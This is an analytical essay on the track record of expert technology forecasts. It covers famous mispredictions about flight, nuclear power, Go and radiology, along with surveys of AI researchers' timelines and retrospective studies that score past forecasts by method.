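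Yudkowsky adds two reasons why most experts would be even worse placed than Wright to predict a breakthrough. First, a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts judge by what they know themselves. Second, researchers always work on whatever is hard with the latest tools, so their work never starts to feel easy, even as the tools improve. He guesses that by 2017 one computer-science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

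At a conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers who thought human-level AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said programs would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50–60%, and it rose to about 70% within months. Language models passed 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held for two years, though narrowly.

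Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a technology is far away, but his historical evidence is weaker. He writes that Fermi and the Wrights "couldn't see it coming three years out". But by June 1939, three and a half years before the first chain reaction, Fermi and Szilard believed that uranium and water could sustain one. They were wrong about the water, as a colleague pointed out, and Szilard turned to graphite, which worked. Fermi's sense of progress was a poor guide before the discovery of fission and quite a good one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he says he did not keep the citation, so that remark is best not counted as evidence.

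The argument also applies to people who feel that a breakthrough is close. Simon and Minsky knew no more than the sceptics about what was still missing. Yudkowsky says much the same, and concludes that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Popular versions often stop there, but The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, although Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, were sitting with Hinton.

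Hinton made a forecast about accuracy and drew a conclusion about jobs. He was partly right about accuracy. In a study that Google researchers published in Nature in January 2020, an AI system read mammograms better than all six radiologists in the comparison. But reading one kind of scan is a small part of radiology, and a test on stored images is closer to a demonstration than a working product.

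The best evidence from ordinary practice concerns radiologists who use AI. In The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. This matches Hinton's 2025 forecast to the New York Times that a combination of AI and a radiologist would interpret most medical images, but it does not show that AI does better alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

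He was clearly wrong about jobs. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). That is only one employer, but there was no sign of a surplus in pay across the United States either, where the average radiologist's salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Even if AI had outperformed radiologists by 2021, it would not have followed that fewer were needed, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and faster reading can lead hospitals to order more scans.

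The New Republic's writer, a trainee doctor who was at university in 2016, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Students had more reason to trust Hinton on what neural networks would learn to recognise than on how many doctors hospitals would hire.

### A hundred years for Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed the board game Go, as saying that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at it. He had noticed that a beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about eight decades earlier than Hut had forecast. Because Hut's field was astrophysics, his error is weak evidence of how well AI experts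 forecast.

Rémi Coulom's forecast about Go is a much better example of Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed team than anything Fermi said. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2014 he told Wired that it would take "maybe ten years" for a computer to beat the best players, though he said he did not like to make predictions. DeepMind did it in less than two years by combining deep learning with the kind of search that Coulom had pioneered.

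Go also had a measure of progress, the number of extra stones a weaker player is given at the start. In 1998 the Go programmer Martin Müller beat a leading program that had 29 extra stones, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat a professional with four. A straight line through the two games reaches zero in 2015. Its accuracy is partly luck, since it has only two points, from games against different opponents, and the first program lost even with its 29 stones. Still, as in chess, a crude line on the right scale gave a better forecast than an expert's impression.

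### Mathematics

In June 2023, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao 2023) that he expected "2026-level AI, when used properly" to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research and many other fields. This assumed that the AI would work with other tools, such as web search and programs that check proofs. He based his forecast on his own use of GPT-4, which gave him useful hints but often produced mathematics that turned out to be nonsense when he read it line by line.

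For a while the forecast looked optimistic. In September 2024 Tao compared working with a newer model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). By March 2026 he was regularly using AI to write code and make images for his research, but OpenAI, which sells such a model, says in the same article that AI remained unreliable in some directions.

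OpenAI presents this as the story of how Tao came to trust AI as an assistant, a smaller role than co-author. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that by August AI was tackling problems that had once seemed beyond it. Tao had no trend data to extrapolate, but both accounts suggest he was right about the direction and not far off on the date.

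Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who lost the bet on driverless taxis, disagreed on the narrower question of whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) puts Christiano's probability at 8% and records Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, but he described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost "no trend to extrapolate".

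In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but neither was good. A forecast of 8% has a Brier score of 0.85 and one of 16% scores 0.71, both far worse than the 0.25 for an even-odds guess. In 2022, bettors on an online prediction market put the chance at about 40% to 58%.

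In a second forecast, which has attracted less attention, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Under the rule he set for choosing that problem, it was problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025. The AI systems that won attention in those years solved neither, so the forecast scores 0.0016. He judged the difficulty of the hardest problems well but underestimated how soon a machine could solve enough of the others.

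### Why the list has no error rate

| Forecast | Basis | Measured trend at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | Poor results from a glider | None | First flight in 1903 |
| Rutherford, 1933: atomic power is "moonshine" | Energy used in splitting nuclei with protons | Yields rose with voltage but were millions of times too low | Chain reaction in 1942, by another method |
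| Fermi, 1939: 10% chance of a chain reaction | First impression of a new discovery | None | Neutrons detected a month later, chain reaction in 1942 |
| Hut, 1997: perhaps 100 years for Go | Weakness of existing programs | A few handicap games | 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years for Go | Building a leading program | Handicap games, pointing to about 2015 | Two years |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in five or ten years | Success of deep learning with images | Falling error rates on photographs, not scans | Partly right about accuracy, wrong about jobs |
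| Tao, 2023: trustworthy co-author by 2026 | Using GPT-4 | Test scores, but not on research | Tao regularly used AI as a research assistant by March 2026 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022: 8% and at least 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Past problems and intuition | Almost none | Gold standard in July 2025 |

Most of these forecasts were wrong, but they are not a representative sample of forecasts by leading scientists. People repeat a forecast when the speaker is famous, the wording is memorable and the mistake is large. If someone had said in 1850 that flight was fifty years away, they would have been nearly right, but people would be unlikely to quote them today.

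A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose scientists make 1,000 forecasts and 100 are badly wrong. If writers remember half of the bad ones and one in a hundred of the rest, their list will have 59 forecasts, 50 of them bad. The error rate on the list is 85%, while the true rate is 10%. If the true rate were 40%, the rate on the list would be 97%. Most forecasts on the list are bad in both cases, and nobody can work out the true rate from it without knowing how much writers forget.

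Scientists disagreed about whether atomic energy could be harnessed. After Rutherford's speech, the Associated Press asked other American scientists what they thought. Three agreed with him, but H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had run out of fundamental discoveries, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that one would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture in 1935. A month later Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had expected atomic energy to be harnessed eventually, but only after people had travelled to the Moon.

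These scientists knew roughly the same physics but disagreed about where it would lead. A writer can make experts look blind or far-sighted by choosing to quote Bohr or Landau. Even the collection by Badash and colleagues is not a fair sample, because it contains only opinions that somebody wrote down and a historian later found.

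## Surveys that ask researchers how far their field has come

Famous quotations are often remembered because they turned out to be right or wrong. Surveys reduce this selection bias by recording every respondent's answer before the outcome is known. In some surveys, AI researchers have estimated what fraction of the way to a goal their field has come, and in others they have predicted when it will get there. The fractional estimates are the most direct record of the researchers' own sense of progress.

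### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good, given how hard the problem was. Just after the conference, he estimated that AI had come 5–10% of the way, and a few others there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

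Over the next five years, he put the question to about 15 researchers he met at talks and workshops, asking each about their own subfield and whether its progress was speeding up.

| Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
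| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not recorded | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not recorded | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | Not recorded | 380 |
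| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not recorded | Over 3,980 |

Some answers don't fit the table. Boi Faltings said programs for constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since passed it. Peter Norvig of Google said speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists his answer without a percentage.

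AI Impacts extrapolated the answers at a steady pace and got a median date of 2392 for human-level AI, assuming it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That is 380 years after 2012, exactly what a single answer of 5% in that year implies. None of Hanson's 2012 respondents mentioned acceleration, but three from 2015 and 2016 said progress had accelerated in the previous two to five years, when deep learning was spreading, so they did not see the pace as steady.

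### The same question in 2016

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked a similar question of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, but let them count from when they entered their area. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out answers from researchers who said their area had already reached human level.

| Time in the area | Answers | Median date at a steady pace |
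|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

Hanson suggested comparing respondents by experience because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains some of the gap between 2056 and 2392, but eight people are too few to tell how much.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for why experienced researchers' answers imply later dates than newcomers' do. Newcomers may overrate recent advances, or most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers saw a faster average pace. In support of the second explanation, 67% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there.

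Acceleration alone would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose two people in the same area, one with twenty years' experience and one with four, agree about where it stands and where human level is. The veteran has seen all the progress the newcomer has, so the veteran's average pace is at least a fifth of the newcomer's, unless the area went backwards before the newcomer arrived. The veteran's forecast can therefore be at most five times as long, and it reaches that limit only if the area made no progress in the veteran's first sixteen years. Measured from 2016, the median forecasts were 146 years for veterans and 28 for newcomers, a ratio of just over five. Some of the difference probably comes from chance, from newcomers with less than four years' experience, or from veterans working in slower areas.

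Later evidence gives little support to the idea that veterans had a more sober view of the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 waves of the survey, reports that in 2023 time in the field had no significant effect on the dates people gave when asked directly about human-level AI. If newcomers were simply more excitable, they should also have given earlier dates.

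The 2023 survey repeated the fractional progress question, and the median answer implied a wait of 19 more years, until 2042, down from 40 years in the 2016 survey. The wait fell by 21 years over a seven-year period, when a steady pace would have shortened it by only seven. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so the change might partly reflect who answered. Still, the simplest reading is that researchers thought progress had sped up, as 60% of them reported for their own areas.

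The answers also have an odd feature that counts against reading them precisely. In 2016, people who gave their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole had a median date of 2052, while people in narrower areas had 2064. It is hard to see how the whole field could reach human level 12 years before its typical part. (AI Impacts gives the sizes of these groups as 69 and 70, which add up to more than the 107 answers it used.)

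### Checking the answers against events

Paul Christiano checked extrapolations from the oldest answers in Hanson's survey and thought they were terrible predictions almost everywhere. He tried ten of the letter puzzles Mitchell had used to study analogy, such as "if *a* becomes *ab*, what does *z* become?", on an OpenAI language model, which gave the answer he expected on nine. He thought the language field had progressed by far more than another 20% between 2013 and 2023. Progress in robotic grasping was harder to measure, but he could not see how anyone would put another decade of it below 10%.

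This criticism applies more to the extrapolation than to the researchers. Cardie was describing 1993 to 2013, and nothing that happened later shows that she was wrong about those years. The test of the extrapolation is whether the field is now where her answer would put it if the pace had stayed the same.

| Subfield | Steady-pace position in 2026 | Actual position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 33% of the way | Models pass for people in short conversations and usually translate everyday prose well |
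| Analogy | 8.5% of the way | Models solve most of the original kind of puzzle, but these test only part of the ability |
| Robotic grasping | Under 2% of the way | Robots fold laundry in demonstrations, but people still do nearly all such work |

The figure for language is clearly too low, and the one for analogy probably is too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. That would be surprising if AI were less than a tenth of the way to human ability at seeing how one problem resembles another. Grasping remains the strongest support for Hanson's view, since robots are still much clumsier than people, although Dollar himself had noticed progress accelerating.

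Vision is hard to score because Meese studied how people see. As Christiano noticed, Meese's 5% may have described how well scientists understood human vision. If so, it doesn't belong in a survey of AI. Computer vision has improved a great deal since the program that got about a quarter of its sentences right. AI helps radiologists find more cancers, and current models can describe an ordinary video accurately. AI can still misjudge unusual scenes, as when a Waymo tried to squeeze past an overhanging pallet.

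### Hanson's defence

Hanson calls his method an outside view, meaning a forecast based on past progress instead of a plan for the work ahead. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) explains that this might be more reliable because people tend to name a date that is much too early when asked when their own project will be finished. In 2015, surveys that asked for a date got answers of thirty or forty years, while Hanson's respondents had seen only 5–10% of the distance covered in twenty years. Perhaps asking for a date encouraged wishful thinking, and Hanson's question corrected it.

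Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey, also listed less flattering explanations, including that Hanson had asked too few people or that both questions were too hard to answer. She wanted to check whether the difference came from the kind of question, and the 2016 survey asked both kinds. When asked directly when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, researchers gave a median of 40 years, or 2056, the same as the fractional answers. In 2023 the fractional answers gave 19 years and the direct answers gave 24. Asking how far a field has come therefore does not reliably make researchers predict later dates, and Hanson's very late date is explained more by whom he asked and when than by the kind of question.

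Hanson's second argument is about which subfields to count. He asked about areas as researchers defined them twenty years earlier, because it is easy in hindsight to define an area around whatever went well. This is a sensible precaution, and judging AI today only by chatbots would be an example of that mistake. But Christiano's check used his list, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Hanson also argues that human-level AI needs human-level ability in most subfields, so the date depends on the slow ones. Slow progress in robotics might still prove him right, at least for definitions that include physical work. The argument is weaker if subfields advance together. In 2012 language, analogy and knowledge representation had separate researchers and programs, and a single language model now does all three. AI Impacts had warned that a few subfields might reach human level long before the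 rest, or that an important one might not exist yet.

### What a steady pace assumes about computing

Progress between 1992 and 2012 came partly from growing resources. The computing power a dollar could buy grew about tenfold every 7.7 years, and researchers had more money to spend. Extrapolating their progress at a steady pace therefore means assuming that these resources will keep growing as fast as they did then.

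Over 372 years, that trend would make computing 10⁴⁸ times cheaper. If the world economy also grew by 3.5% a year and AI kept its share, spending on AI would rise by a factor of more than 10⁵. The largest training run would then use at least 10⁵³ times as much computing as in 2020. GPT-3, a leading language model of that year, took roughly 10²³ operations to train, so the largest run would take about 10⁷⁶. In Ajeya Cotra's model, repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Evolution produced human intelligence, so it is very hard to believe that engineers would need 10³⁵ times more computing to do the same.

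Computers would also reach physical limits and stop improving long before 2392. That date could be right only if human-level AI needs this implausibly large amount of computing, or if progress would stay steady after the growth in computing had ended. More likely, the researchers' percentages rise slowly at first and quickly near the end, like savings that earn compound interest.

Hanson might accept part of this. He has suggested that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms, which would make a large increase in computing necessary. Others doubt that computing is the main obstacle and think AI lacks ideas, in which case a huge figure for computing proves little. But the number of researchers has also grown, so the extrapolation still depends on some input growing for centuries.

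The same reasoning should make people cautious about the earlier dates. Around the time of the 2016 survey, the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Forty years of growth at that rate would multiply the computing used by 10⁴⁰. If researchers' sense of pace in 2016 reflected this burst of spending, extending that pace to 2056 assumed growth that nobody could pay for.

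### The 32 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked its 352 respondents when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened and called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". He judged their dates for a good school history essay (2023) and poker (2019) exactly right. He counted six milestones that came early and six that were late. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

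The tally depends on some disputable grades. Alexander's table has seven or eight late milestones, depending on whether half a year counts as late. He also marks two tasks as reached, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, but marks them as not reached in his later table for the 2022 survey. Both counted as early, so without them the score would be four early and seven or eight late, and the researchers would look somewhat too optimistic.

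Other grades turn on the wording:

- For poker, the task was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Alexander's judges accepted a program called Pluribus, which beat a former champion and other professionals in 2019 but never entered the tournament.
- For StarCraft II, the AI had to beat the best players using only video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but received information about the game in another form.
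- For Atari games, the AI had to outperform professional testers on all of them. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020. Alexander counts the task as not reached, while a more generous judge could say that it came six years early.

The 2022 survey's results suggest that the good score of the 2016 survey was partly luck. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none came late. They expected AI to master poker in 2027, but Pluribus had done so three years before they answered. They may have assumed that a question about an existing ability meant something harder, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between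 the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

He suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, such as five to ten years for something moderately hard, no matter what year they are asked. If so, the forecast date should become a year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical date became three years later, half the shift expected if he is right and nothing else had changed. Forecasts for fusion demonstration plants slipped somewhat faster.

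The largest known errors are in mathematics. In 2016 researchers' median forecasts were that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by 2051 and routinely prove theorems fit for top journals by 2066. By 2022 they had moved these dates up to 2027 and 2037. In 2023 they still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

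In December 2024, a fourth wave of the survey asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions with a million-dollar prize each). According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, thirty years away. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The question required the AI to work without further human help, and the journal milestone, forecast for 2066, required it to choose its own theorems. A stricter reading of these conditions might reduce the forecasting errors by a few years, but hardly by decades.

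### When researchers expect human-level AI

The Expert Survey defines human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what would be feasible and exclude jobs, such as jury service, in which being human is itself a qualification.

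| Wave | Respondents to the whole survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts the second time and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. In response to the same events, researchers changed their distant forecasts far more than their forecasts for the next decade, perhaps because there was less evidence to constrain the distant ones.

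In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better than people, and when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions mean nearly the same thing, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but the dates for occupations were 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after one that asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date.

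*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the same gap but describes the task question as being about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, when it was actually about machines that can do every task. Most professions would be a much easier goal, so a reader might think the gap reasonable.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give human-level AI a 50% chance, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34. To combine both groups into the published date of 2047, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski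 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

Who replied seems to affect the forecasts less than how the question was asked. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and the 2026 review warns that optimists may be overrepresented. The survey's organisers kept the invitation vague, paid people $50, and compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to answer, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates forecast. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who did expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than others, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the overall date slightly earlier.

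Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and she recommended treating them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because policies depend on guesses about the future anyway and a large group of informed people may guess better than whoever is in charge. That is a reasonable case for running the survey, but it does not justify quoting 2047 as though researchers had a settled view.

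The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a separate panel in April and May 2026. It asked when an AI would outperform nine in ten professionals on most of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median expert's date at 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. When the other 20% is included, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones.

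## Past technology forecasts scored by method

Surveys of AI researchers contain only one kind of forecast, so they cannot show whether another method would have done better. To compare methods, several analysts have collected old forecasts, sometimes hundreds at a time, and checked them all by the same rule. Others have run trend models on the data available at some past date and compared the results with expert forecasts from around that time.

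### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight panellists independently rated the forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A rating of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was 2 or lower.

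About 45% of the forecasts passed. The forecasts the panel rated highest included satellites that broadcast directly to homes and widespread business use of computers. Those it rated lowest included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The panellists disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

Albright also divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than 50%. He asked whether Moore's law had made computing easier to predict. This is plausible, because a steady trend can help even forecasters who sense it without plotting it. However, nearly all the forecasts on the list were that something new would arrive, so they were bound to do best in a fast-moving field. A list of things that computers would still be unable to do in 2000 might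 have done badly in the same field. It would have included David Levy's 1973 dismissal of an electronic chess champion as science fiction.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each forecast, but they indicated that they would endorse all but 5–10% of the list. If that means they gave each innovation a chance of about 92.5%, and 45 of the 100 came true, they were overconfident, and their Brier score was 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for even-odds guesses. They would still be overconfident on a milder reading, in which they only agreed that most of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser rejects that reading because the book gives chances as high as 83% for a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, so the chances for the main list should have been above 83%.

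### Right about whether, wrong about when

The Tauri Group, a consultancy, analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2011. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used this work to test whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

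A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, give success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The rate was lower for longer horizons even though the rule allowed them more error. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years, compared with about seven months for a two-year forecast.

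Experts did better when forecasts were scored on whether the event happened at all, regardless of date. A larger share of their forecasts came true by that measure than of forecasts made by any other method. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Herbert Simon's chess forecast is an example, since a computer did become world champion, but thirty years after his deadline. Forecasts based on a scientist's own sense of progress are about when, which the experts in this collection were worse at predicting. The experts may also have been right about whether events would happen partly because they chose to forecast technologies already in development, which are easier to predict.

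The forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is surprising because most of the predicted dates in the histories of AI and fusion were too early. But the error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened, so the comparison excludes technologies that never arrived and probably leaves out the most optimistic forecasts.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. The forecasts covered subjects including technology, population, energy and the economy. The researchers judged 761 clear enough to check, but could establish what had happened for only 435. They left out 12 outliers and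 analysed the remaining 423.

Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This was true of both quantitative and qualitative trend analysis, so reasoning from a trend may help even without a fitted curve. The 2013 study found that accuracy fell beyond about ten years, whereas Mullins found that the horizon made no difference and that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did about as well as those for ten. The results are compatible because Mullins's collection contains almost no forecasts for less than about ten years ahead.

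The comparison of methods is weaker than 423 forecasts would suggest, because they come from only 16 documents, each with its own subject and approach. A UN report on urban and rural population could extrapolate from decades of official statistics. For a 1964 report, the RAND Corporation asked panels of experts about inventions that did not yet exist. If the UN's forecasts were more accurate, the reason could be that population is easier to predict than inventions. Mullins tried and failed to build a statistical model that would predict which forecasts succeed.

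Even with a clear rule, people can disagree about what counts as success. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 would count as realised because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then would not. The same difference between a demonstration and wide use made forecasts about self-driving cars hard to score.

### Forecasts by panels and specialists

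Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts of military technology in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources published around the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior army scientists made 637 assessments of these statements, at least four per statement. A technology counted as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. The scientists could give partial credit, as most did for the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors.

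Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts' overall accuracy to be quite high, and significantly higher for technologies that collect and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons. Albright had also found forecasts more accurate for computing, and Fye and colleagues had found the same for computers and robots. The three results support each other, but in each case the forecasters may have scored better because they predicted progress in a field that was advancing quickly.

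Several features of the study make high accuracy less impressive. Major American weapons programmes often take two decades to go from concept to first use, so a well-informed writer in the late 1990s could describe systems that engineers were already planning. Kott and Perconti suggest that the novelist, Ralph Peters, was so accurate because he was an army intelligence officer. They excluded forecasts that were too vague to judge. They also removed qualifications such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made", which turned tentative forecasts into plain statements that the technology would exist and discarded information about the forecasters' confidence. However, the judges scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so some they marked down could still have come true.

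Scoring forecasters on whether a technology exists is also more lenient than scoring them on its date. In the 1981 study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments into nine that would happen within thirty years and nine that would not. They were right about 13. Random guessing would get at least 13 right only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. Including developments that would not happen was a good idea, because a forecaster who predicted that everything would happen would have scored badly.

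Japan has the longest record of asking scientists in this way. Since 1971 a government agency has surveyed specialists roughly every five years by the Delphi method, in which panellists answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They estimate when each of several hundred developments will happen over the following decades. When the organisers later reviewed the 1971 survey, they found that a little over a quarter of the developments had happened in full and about two thirds at least in part. The result therefore depends heavily on how much credit a partial success deserves. It is also a weak measure of the panel's timing, because a development that came years after the forecast date still counted.

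Nobody can yet score most forecasts of human-level AI against events. The nearest substitute is Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of 95 dated predictions, in which experts' dates were as widely spread as everyone else's. The experts' predictions also resembled predictions that had already failed, so it is hard to believe that their dates came from specialist knowledge.

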